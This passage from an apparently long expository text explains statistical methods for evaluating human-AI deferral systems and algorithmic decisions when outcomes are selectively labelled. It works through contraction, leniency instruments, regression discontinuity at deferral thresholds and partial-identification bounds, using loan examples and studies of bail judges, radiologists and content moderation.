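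4. Compare the failures among the remaining cases with the stricter decision-maker's failures.

Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 800, and 120 of those borrowers default. The strict officer approves 600, and 72 default. To match the strict officer's approval rate, the evaluator takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and removes the 200 that the model ranks riskiest. If 80 of those 200 defaulted, the remaining 600 include 40 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 72.

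This also gives the difference in accuracy. Because of random assignment, the two caseloads contain about the same number of people who would default. At the same approval rate, each avoided default therefore adds one good loan and one correct refusal. The 32 avoided defaults add 64 correct decisions per 1,000 applications, or 6.4 percentage points of accuracy.

However, the 40 defaults reflect both the officer's and the model's decisions, because the lenient officer refused 200 people before the model refused another 200. Working alone, the model might have approved some of the people the officer refused. Suppose it would have approved 50 of them instead of the 50 riskiest of the remaining 600 borrowers, and that eight of those 50 riskiest borrowers defaulted. The model's total would then be 52 if 20 of the newly approved people defaulted, still well below 72, but 82 if all 50 did. It is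 impossible to tell from the records which total is closer to the truth, because neither officer approved these 50 people.

An evaluator can adapt the method to a deferral system by applying it only to the cases the model keeps, since the system's whole gain over the expert comes from those. Suppose the model keeps applicants with a steady job, who make up half of each officer's caseload. The lenient officer approved 450 of these 500 applicants, and 45 defaulted. The strict officer approved 400, and 36 defaulted. If the 50 riskiest of the lenient officer's 450 loans include 21 defaults, removing them leaves 24 defaults, 12 fewer than the strict officer had. The strict officer still decides the other 500 applications, so the deferral system would have 60 defaults instead of 72. This again assumes that the model would have refused everyone the lenient officer refused.

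Contraction requires cases to be assigned to decision-makers at random, at least among cases that arrive at the same time and place. If the lender sent its long-standing customers to the lenient officer, their low default rate would make the model look better than it is. Contraction also can't evaluate a model at approval rates above that of the most lenient decision-maker, which is 80 per cent in the example.

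Finally, the method may have few cases, because it uses only the most lenient person's caseload. In the example, the difference of 32 defaults has a standard error of about 10. With 100 applications per officer, the difference and its standard error would both be about three defaults. Pooling several lenient officers would add data but also lower the highest approval rate that the method can reach.

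### New York's bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach to study bail in New York. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges had released 73.6 per cent of the defendants in the main sample, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear from age, current charge and criminal record. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

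The model gave the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants an average 62.6 per cent chance of failing to appear. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have knowingly accepted it because they thought jail was very harmful. If they knowingly accepted it and ranked defendants correctly, stricter judges would jail everyone that lenient judges would jail, plus the riskiest of the defendants that lenient judges would release.

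Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who heard cases in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these additional defendants could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only about a third did.

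The researchers then started from the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the model choose whom else to jail.

| Judges compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra jailing, percentage points | Fall in failures to appear, judges' choices | Fall with the model's choices | Extra jailing the model needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
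| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 |

The model chose only among people whom lenient judges had released, so every outcome in this comparison was known. A model that made all the decisions would also release people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes are unknown. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the model could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people. Or it could have kept failures to appear at the same level while reducing the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 per cent, a fall of about 42 per cent.

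Filling in outcomes this way is risky, as the loan example with 1,000 applicants showed, but most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were therefore known. The researchers also tried an extreme assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, 58.3 per cent of the reduction in failures and 44.2 per cent of the reduction in jailing remained, leaving cuts of about 14 and 18.5 per cent. The simulation assumes that the court follows the model in every case.

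Kleinberg and colleagues warn of omitted payoff bias, in which a model looks better than a judge because the judge has other aims. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, which is one reason bail suited the study, but judges may still have worried about violence or racial disparities. The researchers therefore checked what else would change if the model chose whom to jail and the number of people jailed stayed the same. Rearrests would fall by 11.1 per cent, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 per cent. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would rise slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 per cent, unless the rule also took account of race.

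These checks cover only the aims recorded in the data. In sentencing, a judge weighs deterrence, retribution and the offender's remorse as well as the risk of reoffending, so a model that predicts reoffending more accurately than a judge may not choose better sentences. The same applies to a deferral system whose score omits something the expert is supposed to consider.

### Leniency as an instrument

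Contraction compares decisions without estimating how all the refused people would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) tries to estimate this by treating the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. A loan officer qualifies if officers differ in how often they approve similar applicants, the lender assigns applications at random, and the officer affects whether the outcome is observed but not the outcome itself.

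Let D be 1 if the officer approves the loan, Y be 1 if the borrower repays, and Z be a number that identifies the officer. Chen and colleagues show that, under one further assumption, the share of all applicants with features x who would repay is

Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x).

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. With two officers, the formula reduces to the difference between their shares of applicants who received a loan and repaid it, divided by the difference between their approval rates. In the earlier example, 68.0 per cent of the lenient officer's applicants received a loan and repaid it, compared with 52.8 per cent of the strict officer's. If all these applicants have the same recorded features, the estimate is (0.680 − 0.528) / (0.8 − 0.6), or 76 per cent.

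The lenient officer made 200 more loans and collected 152 more repayments, a rate of 76 per cent. The formula applies that rate to everyone, including people whom both officers would refuse, so it implies that 760 of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants would repay. Since 680 of those who received loans did repay, it also implies that only 80 of the 200 refused applicants would have.

The further assumption is that, among people with the same recorded features, any unrecorded information that affects how much officers' approval rates differ is unrelated to repayment. This holds if the record contains everything relevant to repayment. It also holds if unrecorded information changes every officer's chance of approving an applicant by the same amount, for instance if evasive answers lower it by 20 percentage points whoever conducts the interview. It can fail if all officers approve people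 who seem very reliable, refuse people who seem dishonest, and disagree only about the cases in between. The 200 extra loans then go to borderline applicants, who may not be typical. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many applications. Without it, random assignment generally gives only a range of possible repayment rates.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes by simulating ten loan officers who used information hidden from the model. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. Classifiers trained with the instrument did better, especially when the hidden information had more influence on approvals. A version that used only the range of possible rates did better than the version that used the formula, even when the formula's assumption held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the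 ratio of covariances is hard to estimate. The simulated officers differed in leniency but all used the hidden information in the same way, which real officers may not do.

### When decision-makers differ in skill

The estimates are easiest to interpret if judges differ only in how much risk they tolerate. A lenient judge would then release everyone a strict judge would release, a condition economists call monotonicity. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu challenged this assumption in a study of radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if all the radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in how readily they diagnosed it, so the differences between radiologists reflected skill as well as caution.

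Differences in skill affect the two methods differently. In contraction, a lenient officer with unusual insight makes the model look better than it is. If the lenient officer refused the 50 people in the earlier example because of unrecorded warning signs, contraction credits the model with those refusals, even though the model would have approved all 50.

With the instrument, a lenient but careless officer can produce an impossible repayment rate. Suppose the officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 280 default. Only 520 people receive a loan and repay it, compared with 528 for the strict officer, so the formula gives (0.520 − 0.528) / 0.2, or −4 per cent. With a less careless officer, the same kind of error might still give a plausible repayment rate.

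Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether New York's lenient judges were better at spotting hidden risks. They trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, then used it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would fail to appear. If the lenient judges were more skilled, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and the model would underestimate this rate. Its predictions were about right for all four stricter groups. This is good evidence that skill did not vary much with leniency on average, but individual judges within each group could still differ.

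Another approach allows equally lenient judges to differ in skill, as long as the average trend across judges is reliable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. It then extends the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released. The method builds on one developed in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) to estimate average misconduct risk by race.

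The choice of trend can change the estimate a lot. In the loan example, 12 per cent of borrowers default at an approval rate of 60 per cent, and 15 per cent default at 80 per cent. Extending a straight line through these points gives a default rate of 18 per cent if everyone received a loan, while the instrument formula gives 24 per cent. The line assumes that the default rate rises steadily as officers approve more people, while the formula assumes that the extra borrowers are typical of all applicants. We cannot tell from the two officers' records which assumption is right, because neither officer approved more than 80 per cent of applicants.

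Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate less because, for most of the risk scores they used as cutoffs, many judges released nearly all defendants at or below the cutoff. They obtained similar results by fitting straight lines, by fitting curves that gave more weight to nearby judges, and by extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge and calculating bounds for everyone else.

Some researchers have replaced monotonicity with a weaker condition, average monotonicity. It allows a generally lenient judge to be strict with a particular person, as long as judges' overall leniency is not negatively correlated with their chance of releasing that person. But *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows that even this condition can fail when judges interpret evidence differently.

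Researchers can also study bail without using differences between judges. *Triage Score* (2026) relies on unconfoundedness instead, on the grounds that its data include everything the judges saw, even the written accounts of each arrest. In a Wisconsin trial, researchers randomised which bail cases came with an algorithm's assessment.

### Testing for prediction mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues pooled New York's judges, which implicitly assumes that they all had the same aims and the same kind of private information. Rambachan (2022) makes this criticism in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* and proposes testing each judge separately. The test checks whether any reasonable aims, combined with any private information at all, could justify the judge's decisions.

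Consider two groups of defendants of the same age and race. People in the first group have often missed court dates, and 45 per cent of those the judge releases fail to appear. People in the second group have clean records, but the judge jails some of them. The outcomes of similar defendants before more lenient judges show that at most 30 per cent of those jailed would have failed to appear.

If the judge applies one risk threshold to both groups, the releases imply that the threshold is at least 45 per cent, and the detentions imply that it is at most 30 per cent. Information the judge learned in court cannot explain this contradiction, because the figures already describe the people the judge actually released and jailed. So the judge must have misjudged the risk or used a different threshold for each group.

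The test therefore requires an assumption about the judge's aims. The judge may be more lenient towards young people, for example, but a history of missed court dates must matter only because it helps predict what the defendant will do. If every recorded characteristic could affect the judge's aims directly, some set of aims would justify any pattern of decisions. The test also needs an upper limit on the risk that the people in jail would pose if released. Random assignment supplies one even if judges differ in skill, so the skill objection is much weaker here.

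In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, who together had heard 243,118 of the cases. After correcting for multiple tests, they found that between five and eight judges failed, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to affect the judges' aims. These are minimum figures, because a judge who passes may still make mistakes that the test cannot detect.

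A judge could also fail because of aims the researchers had not allowed for. Suppose a judge is reluctant to jail married people, the record does not include marital status, and married defendants are more likely to miss court. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that the judge's reluctance could then look like a prediction mistake.

The clearest violations all involved the two lowest or two highest deciles of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only the middle six deciles, every judge passed. The judges who failed had treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

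This pattern suggests a deferral rule in which a model decides the cases with very low or very high predicted risk and the judge decides the rest. Rambachan compared such a rule with the decisions of the judges who had failed the test. He scored each on its worst case, meaning the worst weighted average of missed court dates and detentions consistent with the data. Automating only the extreme cases never did worse than the judges and did up to 20 per cent better, whereas automating every decision did up to 25 per cent worse under some weightings. These results favour selective automation, but the cases date from before New York changed its bail laws in 2019, and a worst-case comparison does not show which arrangement would do best in practice.

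### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges' discretion improves accuracy when they already have an algorithm's advice. Their data covered 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

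A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see less misconduct, regardless of skill. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would follow if the court released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Random assignment and the extrapolation across judges let them include defendants whom the judges had jailed in this estimate.

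On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random. These results depend on random assignment. If the researchers had instead assumed that nobody in jail would have committed misconduct, or that everybody would have, the estimated share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from zero to 98 per cent.

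The better judges seemed to gain from information that the algorithm did not have. Both groups of judges used the recorded risk factors in largely similar ways and overrode the algorithm for similar defendants. To isolate the effect of other information, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded factors. The better judges outperformed the predictions of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues had made a similar comparison in New York and found that a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them. They concluded that the judges' unrecorded reasons mostly added noise.

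Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered when setting bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though such a case provides little information about the next defendant.

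These results do not directly show how judges would perform in a deferral system. The judges saw every case and chose when to depart from the algorithm, whereas a deferral rule can use only the recorded features to select cases. A skilled judge may notice an unrecorded sign that the algorithm is wrong about an apparently routine case, but a deferral system might never send the judge that case. The judges in this city also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the study provides little evidence about what they might learn by questioning defendants.

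Extra information does not guarantee that a person will improve on the model, since most of these judges had such information and still did worse. A court that wanted to send deferred cases only to its better judges would struggle to identify them. The better judges had similar experience and political affiliations to their colleagues, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to show reliably which of the 62 were better than the algorithm.

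## Comparisons of cases just above and below the deferral threshold

Comparisons between judges work because similar defendants come before different judges. A deferral threshold allows a similar comparison without random assignment. Two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that an expert decides one and the model decides the other. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to estimate how deferral changes accuracy. Like medical researchers studying a drug, they ask how the same cases would have turned out without deferral.

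### Deferral as a treatment

Most deferral systems give each case a reject score, which is higher when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, and defer every case whose score reaches a threshold. For 90 per cent coverage, developers set the threshold so that a tenth of the cases in a separate sample reach it.

Each case has two potential outcomes. T(1) equals 1 if the expert would decide the case correctly and 0 otherwise, and T(0) is defined the same way for the model. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0), which is 1 if only the expert would be right, −1 if only the model would be right, and 0 if both would be right or both would be wrong.

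Usually nobody can observe both potential outcomes, but a platform that sent a post to a moderator can also run its model on that post. If it does this for every deferred post and knows the correct answers, it can calculate the average effect on the deferred cases:

τ = E[T(1) − T(0) | deferred].

This is the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the model's. Because the system's whole gain over the model comes from these cases,

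system's accuracy − model's accuracy = share deferred × τ.

Suppose a platform defers 100 of 1,000 posts. The moderators are right about 80 of them, and the model would have been right about 60. The effect on the deferred posts, τ, is 20 percentage points, but overall accuracy rises by only 2 points because the other 900 decisions don't change. An outsider who knows the overall accuracy with and without deferral can calculate τ by dividing the difference by the share of posts deferred, without seeing the model's individual answers.

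Palomba and colleagues describe the overall gain as an inconsistent estimate of τ, the effect on deferred cases, because it does not approach τ as the number of cases grows. The overall gain is still useful as a measure of how much the platform's decisions improve as a whole, but τ is easier to compare with the cost of a moderator's decision.

### Effects on the deferred cases

The researchers tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. Every case had a label and an expert's answer, so they could choose which answers to hide. The table shows results for the CIFAR-10H photographs, using the method that did best on them. The model alone was right on 93.9 per cent of the test photographs.

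| Coverage, per cent | Effect on deferred photographs, points | System's accuracy, per cent | Gain over the model, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 27 | 96.5 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 97.8 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 7 | 97.5 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 95.8 | 1.9 |

The effect grows as the system defers less, because the photographs it still defers are those on which the expert's advantage is greatest. The system with the largest effect is therefore not necessarily the best. Raising coverage from 80 to 90 per cent increased the effect from 20 to 27 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.3 points.

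On hatespeech, a set of tweets, the effect at 90 per cent coverage was 30 points, and overall accuracy rose from 87.8 to 90.8 per cent. The expert alone also scored 90.8 per cent, so deferral spared the expert nine-tenths of the work but was no more accurate than having the expert decide every case. A platform could not learn this from τ, because τ leaves out the tweets that the model kept.

On galaxyzoo, where the task is to recognise smooth galaxies, the model was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the expert 74.3 per cent. The effect of deferral was negative at every coverage below 70 per cent. At 80 and 90 per cent coverage it was 7 and 10 points, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the study's 665 tests.

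Among chest X-rays that the system deferred at 80 per cent coverage, deferral had an estimated effect of 26.2 points for male patients and 14.5 points for female patients. Only the result for men was significant, and Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male but not female patients. The evidence for a difference is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the estimates for women were positive at every threshold and the 12-point gap could be due to chance. The published p-values imply that the gap has a standard error of about seven points.

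### When one party's answers are missing

An outside auditor may not have access to the model's answers on deferred cases, and a hospital that hands some diagnoses to a model no longer gets its doctors' answers on them. In both situations, only one answer is available for each case, either the model's or a human's.

Palomba and colleagues then turn to regression discontinuity, a design that education researchers introduced in 1960. As Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) explain in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, it requires a score, a cutoff and a treatment that depends on the side of the cutoff on which a case falls. Here these are the reject score, the threshold and deferral. Suppose a hospital's system defers X-rays that score 0.60 or more. The model is right on 82 per cent of those just below 0.60, and the doctors are right on 88 per cent of those just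 above. If the two groups are otherwise alike, deferral adds six points at the threshold. In symbols, the effect is

lim(k↓κ) E[T | k] − lim(k↑κ) E[T | k],

where k is the reject score, κ is the threshold and T is 1 if the system's answer was correct. The first term is the accuracy that the deferred cases approach as their scores fall towards the threshold. The second is the accuracy that the model's cases approach as their scores rise towards it.

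The design assumes that the accuracy doctors would achieve and the accuracy the model would achieve both change continuously with the score across the threshold. The model's accuracy just below the threshold then shows how it would have done just above it. This assumption is much weaker than unconfoundedness, because doctors may use information missing from the record as long as that information does not change abruptly at the threshold.

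The estimate holds only at the threshold, because the model decided no X-rays with scores close to, say, 0.95. The doctors' advantage at that score could be far more than six points, and the doctors could be worse than the model on X-rays with low scores. Palomba and colleagues note that an evaluator could cover a wider range of scores if similar experts worked with the same model under several thresholds.

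A local estimate can still help an operator set the threshold. If it is positive, the expert does better on borderline cases and deferring slightly more of them should raise accuracy; if it is negative, the system should defer slightly fewer. At the best threshold the estimate should be near zero, even if deferral helps a great deal at higher scores. In the synthetic data, the best system's accuracy peaked at 40 per cent coverage, where the average effect on deferred cases was 35 points. Consistent with this pattern, the threshold estimates were significantly negative at 30 per cent coverage and below, and significantly positive at 60 per cent and above.

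### Why most threshold estimates on real data were inconclusive

The researchers estimated the effect at nine thresholds for the most accurate method on each of the four real datasets. Only six of these 36 estimates were significant. Five were negative and came from galaxyzoo, and the sixth was 35 points on hatespeech at 90 per cent coverage.

One reason is that few cases lie near any threshold. The test sets ranged from about 880 X-rays to about 5,000 tweets. With 100 cases on each side and both parties right about 85 per cent of the time, even a simple difference in accuracy has a standard error of about five points, and the difference would have to reach about 20 points to pass the corrected test. The true differences were probably also small at many thresholds. On CIFAR-10H, the system's accuracy hardly changed between 50 and 80 per cent coverage, which suggests that the expert and the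 model were about equally good on the photographs reassigned between them.

Evaluators can include cases further from the threshold, but those cases are less alike. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, illustrate this choice with data on 11,306 HIV patients in South Africa. Patients qualified for immediate treatment if their CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, was below 350. Analyzing fewer than 2,700 patients with counts from about 239 to 461, the researchers found that not qualifying for immediate treatment reduced the share who stayed in care by 14 percentage points. When they used only the roughly 120 patients with counts between 346 and 354, they found no significant effect.

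Palomba and colleagues had all the expert's answers, so their one significant estimate on hatespeech, an expert advantage of 35 points, can be checked. The system's overall accuracies imply that the advantage averaged about 30 points in the tenth of tweets with the highest reject scores and about 16 points in the next tenth. If the advantage rises steadily with the score, its value at the boundary lies between the two, so the estimate is probably too high. Estimates that pass a very strict test in a small sample are often exaggerated.

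### What would break continuity

Palomba and colleagues warn that continuity could fail if experts put more effort into deferred cases than they would into others. Experts may also decide a case differently if they know why it reached them. The hospital's estimate would then reflect how doctors perform within the deferral system, and would overstate how well they would have diagnosed the same patients in their old routine. The estimate of the doctors' performance would also include the effect of anything else that changes at the threshold, such as a second X-ray taken only for deferred patients.

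Experts' accuracy can also depend on which other cases the system sends them. In an experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified images of galaxies. They correctly classified about 72 per cent of smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, and about 62 per cent when nine-tenths were. Moving a threshold changes the mix of deferred cases, so an operator who moves it based on a threshold estimate may also change the experts' accuracy.

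Some users who learn how a platform scores posts may edit theirs to land just on the preferred side of the threshold, which can bias the comparison. Evaluators therefore check for jumps at the threshold in the number of cases or their recorded features. They also repeat the analysis at fake thresholds, where there should be no effect. Galaxyzoo failed these checks even though nobody had manipulated anything. Its reject scores were bunched around a single value, so a tiny change in score could separate very different images, and the fake thresholds produced significant effects. Its five negative estimates are therefore doubtful, although the expert was less accurate overall in the full data. A related problem is that simple decision trees produce only a few distinct scores, which, as *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) points out, may leave no cases close to the threshold.

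Passing the checks does not guarantee a valid estimate. Many hospitals recalculate patients' risk scores throughout their stay and alert staff when a score crosses a threshold. An evaluator might compare patients by their highest score, but care given after an early alert can change later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, constructs an example in which an intervention that lowers patients' risk by four points appears to raise it by one. The care raises some later scores and lowers others, so the comparison passes the usual check for a jump in the number of patients at the threshold. Using each patient's first score avoids the problem if early and late interventions work equally well.

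Real systems may also follow their thresholds imperfectly. Among the HIV patients, being on the untreated side of the cutoff reduced the share who started treatment by only 21 percentage points. Dividing the 14-point fall in retention by this 21-point difference gives a reduction in retention of about 67 points for patients whose treatment depended on the cutoff. The same correction would apply if staff sometimes sent cases below the threshold to an expert. The correction is valid only if the cutoff affects outcomes solely through the treatment.

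*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this version of the design to 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier deleted comments that scored above a threshold, but user reports could lead to deletions below it, and other systems could block deletions above it. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments. The study shows that thresholds in a working system can support this kind of analysis, but it measured later behaviour, not whether the deletions were correct.

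### The method still needs correct labels

Regression discontinuity makes up for missing answers from the expert or the model. Palomba and colleagues still assume a correct label for every case when they use it, so their approach does not solve the problem of selective labels. The table gives a hypothetical example of 100 loan applicants on each side of a threshold, where the officer decides the deferred applications and the model decides the others.

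| Applicants near the threshold | Officer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 72 | 48 |
| Approved and defaulted | 8 | 2 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8, unseen | 32, unseen |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12, unseen | 18, unseen |

The model is right more often than the officer among approved applicants (96 per cent of the time against 90), but less often over all applicants (66 per cent against 84). An evaluator who used only the observed outcomes would therefore wrongly favour the model.

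In this case the evaluator can recover the difference by scoring a repaid loan as 1, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0, as in the earlier comparison of logged decisions. The officer scores 64 and the model 46, which gives the correct difference of 18 points. This works because the same share of applicants would repay on both sides of the threshold, and because the lender granted the loans that each party approved.

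Rescoring does not help when the labels are wrong or come from the expert. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the label for each tweet in hatespeech is the majority vote of three people. Palomba and colleagues used a randomly chosen annotator as the expert. At least two of the three people agree with each label, so an annotator drawn from the three will match it at least two-thirds of the time on average, however hard the tweets are. The model's accuracy has no such minimum, so part of the 30-point effect on deferred tweets may come from how the labels were made.

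## Bounds for when experts knew more than the record shows

Many institutions have no randomly assigned cases or past deferral threshold to study, only a log of decisions by experts who had information missing from the log. An evaluator can still work out which levels of accuracy are consistent with such a log. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value.

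### Worst-case bounds

In the loan example, the officer was right about 540 of the 600 approved applicants. The other 400 were refused, so their outcomes are unknown. The officer was right 54 per cent of the time if all 400 would have repaid, and 94 per cent if all would have defaulted.

The model was right about 520 of the approved applicants. Of the refused applicants, it would approve 150 and refuse 250, so its accuracy is lowest if all 150 would default and all 250 would repay. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 52 to 92 per cent. The deferral system's could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, the same range as the officer's.

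These ranges are too wide to be of much use. To compare the model with the officer, an evaluator needs to consider only the applicants on whom the two disagree. The model and the officer are right or wrong together about the 250 applicants whom both would refuse, so those applicants cannot affect the difference. Subtracting the officer's range from the model's ignores this and gives an even wider range, from 42 points worse than the officer to 38 points better. The figure of −42 treats those 250 applicants as good borrowers when scoring the model and as defaulters when scoring the officer.

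| Difference in accuracy, percentage points | Ranges subtracted separately | Disagreements only | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model minus officer | −42 to +38 | −17 to +13 | +1 |
| Deferral system minus officer | −40 to +40 | −10 to +10 | +5 |
| Deferral system minus model | −38 to +42 | −3 to +7 | +4 |

The deferral system differs from the officer only on the 100 applicants whom the officer refused and the model would approve without deferring. The system gains 10 points if all of them would repay and loses 10 if none would. The deferred cases add no uncertainty, because the officer decides them either way.

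### Cancelling shared uncertainty

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, turned this idea into a general method. They split the cases by what each decision rule would do and how the case would turn out, then drop every term that appears on both sides of the comparison. For accuracy, the model's advantage over the officer is

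(only the model approves, would repay) + (only the officer approves, defaults) − (only the officer approves, repays) − (only the model approves, would default),

where each bracket stands for a share of all applicants. In the loan example this is 9 + 1.5 − 3.5 − 6 = 1 percentage point. The lender knows the second and third terms. It does not know the first and last, but it knows that they add up to 15, which gives the range of −17 to +13.

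How much the method helps depends on the measure. It does not help when the measure is the share of approved applicants who repay. The lender already knows that this share is 90 per cent for the officer, so the officer's and the model's figures have no shared uncertainty to remove. The model's share could be anywhere from 72 to 94 per cent.

Guerdan and colleagues consider new rules that use only recorded features, and note that the bounds tend to be uninformative when the new rule also uses unrecorded information. A deferral system uses such information through its expert, so its bounds tend to be uninformative too, unless the expert decides deferred cases exactly as before.

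The researchers tested the method on about 48,000 synthetic records that imitate real data on enrolment in a programme of extra care. Doctors had used an algorithm's risk score to help decide whom to enrol, and the question was whether the algorithm would do better alone. Because the doctors had enrolled only about 1 per cent of patients, the intervals were uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random. They also assumed that patients left out of the programme were between 1/1.2 and 1.2 times as likely to need it as enrolled patients with similar records.

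The comparison used negative predictive value, here the share of unenrolled patients who did not need the programme. Subtracting separate ranges gave an interval that excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. Removing the shared uncertainty gave an interval that excluded zero, in favour of the doctors working with the algorithm, for every group except White patients under 65. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss when missing a patient in need was weighted ten times as heavily as enrolling a healthy one.

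The test shows that cancellation can turn an inconclusive comparison into a conclusive one, but it is weak evidence about the programme. Sampling raised the enrolment rate from 1 to 18 per cent, so the intervals apply to an artificial population. The factor of 1.2 is also a strong assumption if doctors enrolled the patients who seemed most ill. Guerdan and colleagues say their findings are not a conclusive assessment.

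More records of the same kind would not have narrowed the bounds, which depend on the share of outcomes missing and on the evaluator's assumptions. In a simulation, the researchers found tighter bounds for a group with 8 per cent of the cases than for the whole population. Past decisions had selected 65 per cent of the cases in that group, compared with half of all cases.

### Capping how much the experts knew

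The worst case for the deferral system is that all 100 of the applicants in dispute would default. A lender may find this absurd, since only 8.2 per cent of the other applicants the model would approve without deferring defaulted. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the evaluator put a limit on the difference. If μ₁ is the rate of the outcome among selected cases with certain recorded features, and π₀ is the share of such cases that past decision-makers did not select, the overall rate is

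μ₁ + π₀ · δ,

where δ is the difference in rates between unselected and selected cases. Setting δ to zero gives unconfoundedness, and leaving it free gives the worst-case bounds. In between, the evaluator can assume, for example, that refused applicants would default at most twice as often as approved applicants with the same features.

The table applies such a cap to the 100 disputed applicants. It also assumes that they would default at least as often as the 550 applicants whom both the officer and the model approved.

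| Cap on the ratio of default rates | Highest possible default rate, per cent | Deferral system's gain over the officer, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 8.2 | +8.4 |
| 2 | 16.4 | +6.7 to +8.4 |
| 4 | 32.7 | +3.5 to +8.4 |
| 6.1 | 50 | 0 to +8.4 |
| No assumptions | 100 | −10 to +10 |

The true default rate among the 100 is 25 per cent, about three times the rate among the approved applicants. A cap of 4 therefore gives a range that contains the true gain of 5 points and rules out a loss. A cap of 2 gives a narrower range that excludes the true gain.

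The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, instead limits how much hidden information could have influenced past decisions. It assumes that the odds of a decision given the recorded features differ by at most a factor of Γ from the odds given those features and the potential outcome. If officers approved 80 per cent of salaried applicants, the odds of approval were 4 to 1. With Γ = 2, the odds for a particular applicant could be between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, which puts the true propensity between 0.67 and 0.89. In a weighted estimate, each salaried loan would represent between 1.125 and 1.5 applicants. For self-employed applicants, with a propensity of 0.3, each loan would represent between 2.2 and 5.7, so the uncertainty is much greater where approval was rarer.

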